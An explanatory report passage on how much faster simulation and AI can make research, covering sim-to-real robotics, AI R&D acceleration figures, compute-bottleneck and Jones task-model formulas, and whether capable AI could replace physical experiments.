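OpenAI measured how much performance dropped between simulation and a physical robot hand in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). The hand had to turn a block to a series of target positions, and the researchers counted how many it reached in a row, up to 50, before dropping the block or getting stuck.

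| Training | Where the controller ran | Average targets reached in a row |
|---|---|---|
| With randomisation | simulator | 43 |
| With randomisation | real hand | 19 |
| Without randomisation | real hand | 1 |

The hand worked fairly well with randomisation and hardly at all without it, but the controller still scored less than half as much on the real hand as in simulation. Results also varied widely between attempts. The training covered about 100 years of simulated practice in 50 hours, roughly 17,500 times real time. Without randomisation it would have needed only about three years of practice, so most of the simulated practice went towards making the controller robust.

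Methods have improved a lot since 2018, and walking learned in simulation now transfers to real robots much better than it did then. Handling objects remains harder to simulate, because a small error in friction can determine whether a cup slips. Cloth, food and cables are even harder, because predicting how they change shape takes a lot of computing.

A *learned world model* may help with these. It is a neural network trained on recordings, often video, to predict what a robot's sensors will register after each action, so nobody has to write down the physics of a towel. This makes it a surrogate trained on test data, in this report's terms. The robot's controller can then practise on the model's predictions. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues used this method to teach a four-legged robot to roll off its back, stand up and walk after about an hour of real-world practice,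 with no conventional simulator.

World models can also screen controllers before a hardware test. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers used a video-generating model to predict how well eight versions of a two-armed robot's controller would perform, then checked the predictions in more than 1,600 trials on real robots. Like any surrogate, a world model is least reliable in situations for which it has few recordings, and these situations are often the rare accidents that a robot's owner most wants to prevent.

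Hardware trials are therefore the slowest step, especially when a robot has to be very reliable. As a rule of thumb, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. At a minute each, that takes one robot 50 hours. For a failure rate below one in 100,000, the team needs 300,000 trials, or about seven months of non-stop work. A hundred robots could finish in just over two days, but the team may have to repeat many of the trials whenever it changes the controller. Wear tests, like ageing tests on alloys, don't get shorter when the team runs more of them at once.

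### AI research has no physical prototype

An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method can test it by writing code and training a model, without waiting for a workshop or a clinical trial. If physical steps were the only thing holding other fields back, AI research should speed up dramatically once AI can write the code.

But AI researchers face a gap like the one between a surrogate and a physical test. Training a full-size model is expensive, so they try ideas on small models and extrapolate. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train the large one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2024 that the main training run for its V3 model took just under two months on 2,048 chips. Writing code faster doesn't shorten such a run unless the code is also more efficient.

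Making one calculation faster may only slightly shorten an AI model's training. In 2025 Google announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that improves programs, had made an important calculation in the training of its Gemini models 23% faster. Total training time fell by 1%, because that calculation took up only about a twentieth of it. This still saved Google a lot of money, and many such improvements could add up.

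Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", even though AI now writes most of the company's new code. AI's share of that code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. However, about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), which also reports that Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment.

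Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reports. Both statements can be true, because if new ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at the same rate. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking some weeks after the report. The report is better evidence than his opinion on whether progress had sped up by October, because it is based on a measured trend, but a steady trend doesn't show how fast the lab would have progressed without AI.

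Anthropic reports larger changes in its researchers' work. According to a securities filing described by Infobae (2026), its Claude models wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

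The amount of code is a poor measure of the pace of research, since 45 times as much code may contain far fewer than 45 times as many useful ideas. The 26% is more relevant, though it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that work had taken 26% of the company's research time and now took none, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Humans still supervise the work, so the actual speed-up is probably smaller. But if the share keeps growing as fast as it did between February and August, the maximum speed-up will rise quickly; it would be tenfold at a share of 90%.

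The strongest sign of acceleration is OpenAI's record of *pretraining loss*, published in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to a model's size and training data, would suggest a slowdown.

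This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI research can't speed up. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the acceleration, which could also have come from more computing power, better data or a person's good idea. The figures also come from one company and one kind of text. They fit Google DeepMind's findings if OpenAI has found a better method than Google has, or if loss can fall quickly without the model becoming more useful as quickly.

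Experts were already divided before these results. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports on a July 2025 workshop. Some observers saw the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. A year later, one lab estimated that AI was leading a quarter of its research, which makes the second view harder to defend.

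### Is computing power the next bottleneck?

If AI takes over the rest of the researchers' work, computing power for experiments may become the limit. Sceptics of very fast progress argue that nobody can reliably predict which training methods will work, so someone has to try them, and each trial uses chips. Better planning would get more from those chips at first. But as researchers use up the easy ideas, each new idea would need more experiments, and progress with a fixed number of chips would slow again.

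*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out this argument and replies to it. Its mathematical version uses a formula that economists apply to workers and machines. Suppose a lab's computing power stays fixed and its research labour grows to L times today's level. If labour and computing power matter equally at the start, progress becomes Y times as fast, where

Y = (½ × L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ)

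The number ρ (rho) measures how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. When ρ is negative, even unlimited researchers could make progress at most 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes Y = √L, which has no upper limit. The table shows how much faster progress would become.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
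| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI, the research group whose argument the essay quotes, cited an estimate from US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold. Epoch said it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. The choice of ρ makes little difference when labour has grown only tenfold, as the first column of the table shows, but it makes a very large difference later.

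There are good reasons to doubt that estimates of ρ from factories apply to AI research. Most factory studies compare cases where the ratio of workers to machines differs by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. The studies also look at adding workers of the same ability, whereas AI researchers may become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. Finally, long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero because factories find better ways to use extra workers over the years, and AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise their work in weeks.

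The essay's best reply is that a lab with a fixed number of chips can run more experiments as methods improve. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train an equally capable model, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Sceptics can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. But over the decade before the essay, the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, so the world's chips could run fewer experiments of that size. Because progress in methods did not slow to match, researchers must have been learning a lot from smaller experiments.

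A comment on the essay raises a different objection to the formula, using an imagined world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal person. With ρ at −0.4, the formula would imply that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make progress in that world only a few times faster than Bob does alone. Real companies are already much faster than that. The formula gives sensible ceilings only if labour and computing power happen to be in balance today, and nobody has shown that they are.

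These objections make the low ceilings doubtful but don't show that there is no ceiling. The essay puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because its author talked to AI researchers and finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible. But researchers may overestimate what additional researchers could do. The essay also gives a 10% to 40% chance that better methods alone could add as much within a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power.

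Either a shortage of chips or the human attention that 88% of code changes still needed would explain Google DeepMind's steady trend, so the trend doesn't settle the dispute. Progress should speed up as that percentage falls if people are the bottleneck, but not if chips are, in which case labs will have to wait for more of them. AI companies can buy more of today's chips fairly quickly when factories have spare capacity, but a new AI chip takes three to four and a half years to reach production, and only part of that time is design work that AI could speed up.

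## How much can faster simulation raise a whole field's rate of progress?

A field such as battery research consists of many projects at different stages, all competing for the same money and people. When simulation becomes cheap, a single project can only get through its own steps sooner, but a field can also spend less on computing and more on experiments, so it can gain more than Amdahl's law allows a single project. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) gives a formula for the field's gain. With his example figures, making simulation 100 times as productive would make a field progress about 1.4 times as fast, and making it infinitely productive would add very little more.

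### Research as a set of tasks

Jones divides research into tasks. For a cancer drug, these include finding the mutation that causes the disease, working out the shape of the protein involved, finding a compound that acts on it, and testing the compound in cells, animals and people. People do some of the tasks, and machines, meaning any research equipment from a computer to a centrifuge or a telescope, do the rest. A laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

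The rate of progress is an average of how much the laboratory gets done on each task, and a number called θ (theta) sets the kind of average. If θ is 1, it is the ordinary average, and excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. The lower θ is, the more the weakest tasks hold back progress. Jones mostly uses −1, which gives the harmonic average. Jones (2026) explained the difference in a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI in Research & Development*, using the example of a field whose productivity is 1 at every task and then becomes infinite at half of them. The ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic average rises only to 2.

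Jones wrote his formula for AI, but it works for any machine that improves, including simulation. Let s be the share of the field's spending that goes on machine tasks, ν (nu) the fraction of those tasks that simulation does, and κ (kappa) the number of times more productive simulation becomes. The field then progresses η (eta) times as fast, where

η = (1 − ν(1 − κ^(−b))s)^(−1/b), with b = θ ÷ (θ − 1)

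Labour accounts for about two thirds of research and development spending in US and OECD figures, so Jones sets s to one third. With θ at −1, b is one half. If simulation does half of the machine tasks and becomes 100 times as productive, κ^(−b) is 1/√100, or 0.1. The bracket is then 1 − ½ × 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.85, and η is 1 ÷ 0.85², or about 1.38.

| Gain in simulation's productivity | Progress if simulation does half of machine tasks | Progress if it does all of them |
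|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.27 times as fast | 1.68 times as fast |
| 100 times | 1.38 | 2.04 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.44 | 2.25 |
| Unlimited | 1.44 | 2.25 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first gains in simulation speed. If these gains were the same as the speed-ups of individual runs, going from GM's hundredfold speed-up to the fastest fusion surrogate's three-millionfold would make a field progress only about 4% faster.

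Assuming that simulation makes up half of all machine tasks is also generous, because the non-labour third of spending includes buildings, materials and electricity. If simulation took 5% of a field's budget, even infinitely fast simulation would make progress only about 1.11 times as fast. Simulation's share of spending shrinks as it gets cheaper, so each further improvement speeds up progress less than the one before.

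### Moving the money

A simpler calculation would give lower figures. If machine tasks make up a third of the work and become instant, two thirds of the work remains, so progress is 1.5 times as fast. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites the same result for the whole economy from the economist Charles Jones, who found that perfectly automating all cognitive labour, roughly a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%.

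Benjamin Jones gets 2.25 because his laboratory also saves the third of its budget that it used to spend on machine tasks, so it can spend 1.5 times as much on everything else. With θ at −1, the two effects multiply to give 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If simulation does only half of the machine tasks, each effect is 1.2 and their product is 1.44.

A laboratory can move money this way, but the money often can't shorten an experiment. An ageing test on an alloy, for example, takes the same time on any budget. More money pays for more tests at once, which helps a field with twenty promising alloys and furnaces for only ten. It helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, as the design of the ARC power station depends on SPARC's results. The gain in such a field would be closer to 1.2 than to 1.44.

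Prices may also rise. Jones assumes that wages and equipment costs stay the same, which is reasonable for one laboratory. But if every battery company moves its savings from computing to cell testing in the same year, the test laboratories will fill up and charge more until someone builds new ones.

### Taking over tasks instead of speeding them up

The gain is much larger when machines take over tasks that people used to do. The next table uses another of Jones's formulas, again with θ at −1 and a third of spending on machines. Machines do half of all research tasks at the start. The last column gives the ceiling on the gain, however much the machines improve.

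| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines no better than now | 10 times better | 100 times better | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Machines that are ten times better and take over 90% of human tasks speed up progress by a factor of 14. Infinitely good machines that take over half of the tasks speed it up by a factor of only nine, so even these have to take over slightly more than half to make a field progress ten times as fast.

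The ceiling rises quickly because each task taken over raises it in two ways. If people keep only a tenth of their tasks, there is a tenth as much human work to delay the rest, and the laboratory can spend ten times as much on each remaining task. Together, these effects make the ceiling 100 times higher than the 2.25 in the first row.

The figure of 225 depends on every machine becoming infinitely productive, including wind tunnels and particle accelerators. If half of the existing machine tasks stay as they are, the same calculation gives about 18. Even if AI took over every human task, the gain would be only 36, because wind tunnels and other machines would still limit how fast the field could progress.

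A surrogate that finishes a crash simulation in a minute speeds up a task that computers already do. If engineers trust a simulation enough to skip a round of crash tests, it also reduces the need for technicians' work and test tracks. A carmaker can therefore save more by dropping a prototype round than by running simulations faster, and a whole field can likewise gain more from replacing physical tests than from faster simulation.

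A better technology may do existing tasks more efficiently and also take on new ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of AI research, separates how much each advance reduces the computing a given amount of research needs from how much it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. Gains from simulation can be divided in a similar way, but most published results are about efficiency. Companies report how much faster their runs are far more often than how many physical tests they have stopped doing.

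### AlphaFold and the rest of drug discovery

AlphaFold shows how a huge gain at one task can become a small gain for a field. Biologists used to work out a protein's shape through slow experiments, but AlphaFold can now quickly predict the shapes of a very wide range of proteins. If the goal is to know the shapes of proteins, progress has sped up enormously.

Working out a protein's shape is one early step in developing a cancer drug. Researchers also need to know how cells chemically modify the protein after making it, which affects what it does. They then have to find a compound that blocks the protein strongly with few side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. Jones calls AlphaFold a huge achievement, but says it won't make the discovery of cancer medicines ten times as fast. By his formula, even if working out protein shapes had taken a tenth of all spending on drug research,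 making it free and instant would speed up the field by only about 1.23 times.

A technology can also depend on several fields, and the slowest then limits its progress. A fusion power station needs advances in both plasma physics and wall materials. If plasma physics sped up tenfold and materials research not at all, the harmonic mean of the two speedups would be only about 1.8.

Jones expects AI to have its biggest effects in fields where researchers already do all their work on computers, such as algorithm design.

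### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Nearly all of these ceilings depend on θ being about −1. Jones takes that value from a 2019 study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimate was below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one.

But that study varied the people doing the research, not the machines, as Jones acknowledges in a footnote. It is good evidence that a brilliant scientist can't fully make up for a weak colleague. Fast simulation might make up for a shortage of experiments better or worse than that, and we can't tell from the study which is true.

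In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (2023), Growiec, McAdam and Mućk compared US spending on research equipment and labour with patent applications from 1968 to 2019. They found that equipment and labour can replace each other somewhat more easily than Jones assumes. Their estimates correspond to a θ between about −0.43 and −0.25. The table shows how much this changes the earlier example, in which simulation does half of the machine tasks.

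| θ | Simulation 100 times as productive | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely low, so no task can make up for another | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| −1 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| −0.43 | 1.56 | 1.84 |
| −0.25 | 1.70 | 2.49 |

The choice of θ matters for both a hundredfold and an unlimited gain, though less for the hundredfold one. The estimate by Growiec and colleagues fits the question better than one based on teams of people. But it covers the whole country and all kinds of equipment, and a patent count gives a minor improvement the same weight as a major invention.

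Estimates for a single field can contradict each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well researchers' work can replace computing power at leading AI companies. In its main model, the two replace each other easily, so there is no ceiling. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that matter, they can hardly replace each other. Economists haven't settled this even for AI research, where the experiments run on computers, so a precise θ for battery chemistry deserves little trust.

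Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't seem to understand the economy vastly better than before. According to Jones, the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 in five decades, while productivity across the economy has roughly tripled. These comparisons are strong evidence against the idea that speeding up one task endlessly will speed up everything else. They are less useful for estimating θ, because nobody knows how fast economics would have progressed without computers, and Jones admits that it is hard to say how to measure that progress.

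His list of tasks is also fixed, but researchers can redesign their work around a cheap tool. Oil companies once mapped underground rock as a series of flat slices because a full three-dimensional picture would have taken too much computing. When computing became cheap enough, in about 1982, they switched to three dimensions, which changed how they explored instead of just speeding up the old method. Redesign takes years, so estimates from short periods may overstate how strong the bottlenecks are in the long run.

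A new tool can also create more work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who points out that computers transformed some of the main tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important work.

### When simulation improves the experiments

In Jones's model, better simulation helps experiments only by freeing money for them. In practice, it can also make each experiment more likely to succeed. The filter for new materials cut the number of laboratory tests per find from 1,000 to 63, which made each test about 16 times as productive. If testing had been limiting the whole field's progress, this gain alone could have made progress far more than 2.25 times as fast.

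Agrawal and colleagues model science as four stages: choosing a question, forming an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. They see AI mainly as a way to search huge numbers of possible questions, ideas and designs. In their model, a field's productivity is the four stages' productivities multiplied together. In the simplest version, making the design stage ten times as productive makes the whole field ten times as productive, and there is no upper limit on such gains.

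This is too optimistic for faster runs, which on their own only make the materials filter's list longer. Multiplying the stages makes more sense for gains in accuracy, which raise the value of every later test. Agrawal and colleagues think experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time, and that science will still need human judgement, especially where data is scarce.

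Oil exploration is a real example. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that an oil company has about a 70% chance of drilling a successful well with three-dimensional mapping, and 30% to 35% without it. Mapping therefore cuts the average number of wells per success from about three to 1.4. The company still has to drill those wells, and an offshore well costs about $650 million on average.

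### What more computing bought in weather and oil

Thompson and colleagues measured how decades of growing computing power affected several fields. Weather forecasting should be one of the best cases for simulation, because forecasters can check every prediction within days, at almost no extra cost, without running an experiment.

Between 1956 and 2017, the computing power that US government forecasters used grew nearly a trillionfold. The average error in their three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F (3.2°C) in 1972 to 3.0°F (1.7°C) in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power took about six years on average and was associated with an improvement of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit.

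Forecasts need so much more computing partly because the solver divides the atmosphere into blocks, and making them half as long in every direction takes about eight times as much computing. Forecasters would like blocks one kilometre wide with more detail inside them, which would take about 2,000 times as much. If the trend continued, that increase would improve the three-day forecast by about 1.1°F.

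A surrogate that matched the solver's accuracy with a thousandth of the computing would reduce forecast error about as much as a computer 1,000 times as powerful, which is one degree Fahrenheit on this trend. Because κ in Jones's formula measures the gain in what simulation achieves, the run speed-up can't simply be substituted for it. A hundredfold increase in computing would cut the forecast error from 3.0°F to about 2.3°F. If that counts as a 1.3-fold gain, the formula gives a field-wide speed-up of about 4% instead of 38%. This measure is crude, because a slightly better forecast can be worth a great deal to a farmer deciding when to harvest, but it shows how much the field-wide speed-up depends on what faster runs are used for.

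Thompson and colleagues probably overstate how much computing has improved weather forecasts. They find that computing power accounts for 94% of the variation in the error of three-day forecasts, but satellites, weather models and computers all improved over the same decades, so the statistics can't fully separate their effects. Their stronger evidence is that forecasters test whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast before they ask for a bigger computer.

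In oil exploration, more computing had a larger effect, but the problem also got harder. When BP used ten times as much computing, its success rate for exploratory offshore wells was about 43 percentage points higher. With the same amount of computing, the rate fell by about 14 points a year, because companies had already drilled the easier sites. By these figures, BP would have had to slightly more than double its computing every year to keep its success rate steady, but it increased its computing by about 70% a year.

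These numbers come from BP alone. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies, but dropped two for lack of data and a third because its data looked unreliable. The success rate of American drilling in general did rise, from 10% in the 1940s to 70% in the 2010s, so better methods can more than make up for sites being harder.

### Research gets harder as simulation gets better

Other fields also need more research effort for each advance. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and companies, and found that effort was rising substantially while results per researcher fell sharply. Its best-known example is the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which by 2014 took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

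Chip designers had better and better simulation throughout those decades. This did not stop the decline, but it may have slowed it a lot. Nobody could design a modern chip by hand, so without simulation the doublings might have ended long ago.

Some researchers dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input rose, while firms' growth after allowing for their patents fell. If this finding is right, part of the problem comes after the research, when companies try to turn ideas into growth, and better simulation in the laboratory may do little about it. Growiec and colleagues offer a third explanation, that research equipment has become scarce. That would make cheap simulation more valuable,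 at least where it can replace other equipment.

For chips, Bloom and colleagues' measure is more direct than a patent count, because each doubling is the same achievement. The 18-fold rise happened between 1971 and 2014, so researchers' productivity fell by 6.8% a year. A one-off 1.44-fold gain would offset only a little over five years of that decline.

Jones makes a similar point about his own figures, which describe how fast a field moves just after its machines improve. If each advance makes the next one harder, the boost fades. If the boost lasted and permanently raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's instead of about 15 times.

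Faster runs alone can't produce a lasting gain, because their benefit is limited. To offset a decline as steep as the one in chips, machines would have to keep taking over tasks. With θ at −1 and machines already as good as they could be, they would need to take over about 3% of the remaining human tasks every year to keep progress steady.

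## Could more capable AI do without most physical experiments?

In Jones's model, the largest gains come when machines take over work that people do, and in many fields much of that work is running experiments. Forecasters who expect cures or cheap fusion within a few years of very capable AI tend to assume it will need few new experiments, while those who expect a much longer wait tend to assume it will need nearly as many as human researchers do. The answer probably depends on the task. AI could replace many of the tests engineers use to choose between designs whose physics is well understood, but few of the trials that show how a drug affects people over several years.

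### Known laws, unaffordable calculations

The case for replacing experiments is that physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter, including metals, plastics and living cells. The most important, Schrödinger's equation, describes how electrons behave. In principle, an AI could use it to work out the properties of a new alloy or medicine before anyone made it.

In practice, the calculation is far too large. To describe one electron on a grid with ten points in each direction, a computer has to store 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000, numbers. Electrons affect each other, so for two of them it needs a number for every combination of their positions, which makes a million. In general,

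numbers to store = 10^(3 × number of electrons)

Describing the quantum state of a molecule with 100 electrons would take 10^300 numbers, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Smidt notes in *Physics Is Different* (2026) that physicists can solve the Schrödinger equation exactly only for hydrogen, which has one electron. For nearly everything else they rely on approximations, such as the density functional theory used in GNoME's crystal predictions. A surrogate trained on those approximations inherits their errors, so Smidt considers checks against experiments or more accurate theory indispensable.

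Learned models might still find better shortcuts than people have. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who led the team that invented neural operators, makes this case in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (*Daedalus*, 2026). She argues that science has plenty of ideas but too little time and money to test them, so an AI that only proposes more ideas doesn't help scientists find the ones that work. In her view, AI can contribute most by reducing the number of experiments that scientists need.

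Her best evidence comes from weather forecasting. Her team's neural operator, FourCastNet, is tens of thousands of times faster than conventional forecasting models, and she reports that it is also more accurate. It was able to outperform them because it learned from about forty years of weather records that combine satellite observations with physics, rather than only a solver's results.

But those records exist only because people had already made the measurements. Duraisamy (2025) makes the same point about AlphaFold in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. He estimates that its training data probably took biologists 100,000 years of doctoral work to produce. Most fields have no comparable dataset. Anandkumar also acknowledges that some AI weather models can't forecast events more extreme than any in their training data. She hopes that building physical laws into the models will help, and it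 may, but a breakthrough is likely to involve conditions that nobody has recorded.

### Learning more from each experiment

A more capable AI might also need fewer experiments because it reasons better about each one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. They concede that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. They compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, but no car can cut it below the hour spent in the shop. That hour stands for the time experiments take, and they think a clever AI could shorten it too, because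 extra thought can often make a test faster or unnecessary.

For example, a more capable AI could test many things at once and work out afterwards which of them had an effect. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one by one could take nearly 1,000 tests. A chemist could instead mix them into ten pools, putting each compound into a different combination of pools. The pattern of pools that kill the bacterium then identifies the compound, because ten yes-or-no results can distinguish 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities. All ten tests can run on the same day. The results are harder to interpret if the compounds interfere with each other, but better reasoning could help with that.

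More capable AI could also run many quick, unreliable tests in place of a slow, reliable one. If each quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 tests is right about 98% of the time. This works only if the tests are wrong for different reasons. If all 25 test a drug in mice, and it works in mice but not in people, they will all be wrong.

Running experiments in parallel is harder when the choice of each one depends on the result of the last. Suppose a project needs five experiments in sequence, each taking a year, and each result could lead to any of ten next experiments. A team could finish in one year by running every possible experiment at once, but that would take 11,111 experiments instead of five. If an AI could narrow the ten options after each result to two, 31 experiments would be enough. Good predictions can therefore save a lot of waiting even when they are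 far from certain. They don't help if a later experiment needs something the earlier ones have to produce, such as an alloy that nobody has managed to make.

Sometimes existing data contains the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein's general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured long before, so careful thinkers could tell the theory was right without waiting for the eclipse observations of 1919. They put that wait at eight years, which fits only if it began with Einstein's 1911 prediction of how far the sun bends starlight. That prediction was half the correct value, and Einstein corrected it in 1915 by reasoning alone, before anyone had measured the bending. The history therefore supports their argument better than their account does. But Mercury's orbit is unusually simple and well measured, while a cell has thousands of interacting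 molecules, only some of which biologists have measured.

Their other historical example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. This shows how quickly researchers can remove a bottleneck once they concentrate on it. But they did so by making the measurements faster, not by doing without them, and the whole project still took 13 years.

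### Chaos, missing measurements and slow processes

Some systems are hard to predict even when scientists know the equations, because small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days. More intelligence helps little with this, but engineers can often avoid the problem. A car designer, for example, needs the average drag, not the path of each swirl of air. The weather model FourCastNet runs many forecasts from slightly different starting points to estimate how likely each outcome is.

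Physical experiments are harder to avoid when small details affect the whole system. Clouds are too small for global climate models to simulate directly, yet they are among the biggest sources of uncertainty about future warming. Anandkumar notes that simulating them directly with current methods would take several orders of magnitude more computing than is available. A faster learned model may help if researchers can get accurate examples to train it on.

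A simulation also needs numbers that somebody has to measure. Boeing's engineers could calculate the blast pressure in a T-7A cockpit, but had little data on how much a pilot's brain can withstand. Sometimes engineers don't know which details to include. Designers at the National Ignition Facility, for example, learned from failed shots which imperfections mattered.

Dsouza (2026), in *The Physical World is the Hidden Compute*, describes an experiment as a way of getting the world to do a computation. A chemist can mix two liquids and measure the result without calculating what every electron does. An AI without a laboratory has to do that computation some other way, and a simulator can't reveal effects that its builders left out. Dsouza expects AI to speed up mathematics and programming most, because a computer can check a proof or a program quickly. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind,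 similarly said at Davos in January 2026 that natural science is harder to automate, partly because you don't necessarily know whether a predicted compound or physical result is correct, according to a transcript in the newsletter A Letter a Day.

Dsouza expects AI to collect new data by using simulations to choose the most informative experiments and robots to carry them out. He says such a system would need both simulations and physical experiments, because experiments are slow and simulations can be wrong. The system would give researchers far more results per week, but it would not make each experiment shorter.

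Some experiments are slow because the process they measure is slow. Engineers can test a metal part for fatigue by loading it 100 times a second, so 100 million loads take less than 12 days. But if the part also rusts between loads in normal use, the fast test will miss most of the rust. Waiting may then be the only way to learn how the two kinds of damage combine, at least until someone has measured enough parts to model it.

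Duraisamy, who works on turbulence, uses Amdahl's law to estimate how much AI could speed up whole fields. He guesses that AI can speed up about 90% of the work in pure mathematics, which allows at most a tenfold speed-up overall, and 30% in commercial aviation, which allows at most about 1.4-fold. Even with perfect AI, aviation would still need prototypes, thousands of hours of tests, regulatory approval and new factories.

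These figures illustrate his view but are weak evidence for it, because he assumes the point in dispute when he counts physical tests as part of the 70% that AI can't speed up. If simulation could remove half of that 70%, the share that AI can speed up would rise to 65% and the ceiling to 2.9. Duraisamy accepts that the proportions could change as AI improves, and that it might create tools that remove physical bottlenecks in ways nobody has imagined, but he rules out a tenfold speed-up in aviation. His case is strong there, since regulators, factories and airlines would still take time even if simulation replaced every test flight.

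### Dario Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposes asking about the *marginal returns to intelligence*, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and more intelligence may add little to a very smart AI that is limited by something else. The other limits Amodei lists are the speed of the outside world, missing data, unpredictable systems, human rules and physical laws. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.

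He thinks these things will severely limit intelligence at first, but that it will gradually get around many of them. For example, an AI might develop a cell test that replaces a slow animal experiment, or help design a bigger particle accelerator.

He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct laboratories. He argues that over half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing cells, and that better thinking could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

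Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them some minimum number of times to learn what nobody can deduce. If a treatment needs four attempts and each takes a year, developing it will take four years however clever the AI is.

Amodei's forecast therefore depends heavily on how long each attempt takes. Drug trials now last roughly two to seven years, so four attempts in sequence would take 8 to 28 years. Amodei expects about one year per drug, because he thinks drugs that barely work cause much of the delay. Doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients a trial needs to about a quarter, so if detecting a drug that slows a disease by 25% takes 1,600 patients, detecting one that slows it by 50% takes about 400. He cites the Covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months.

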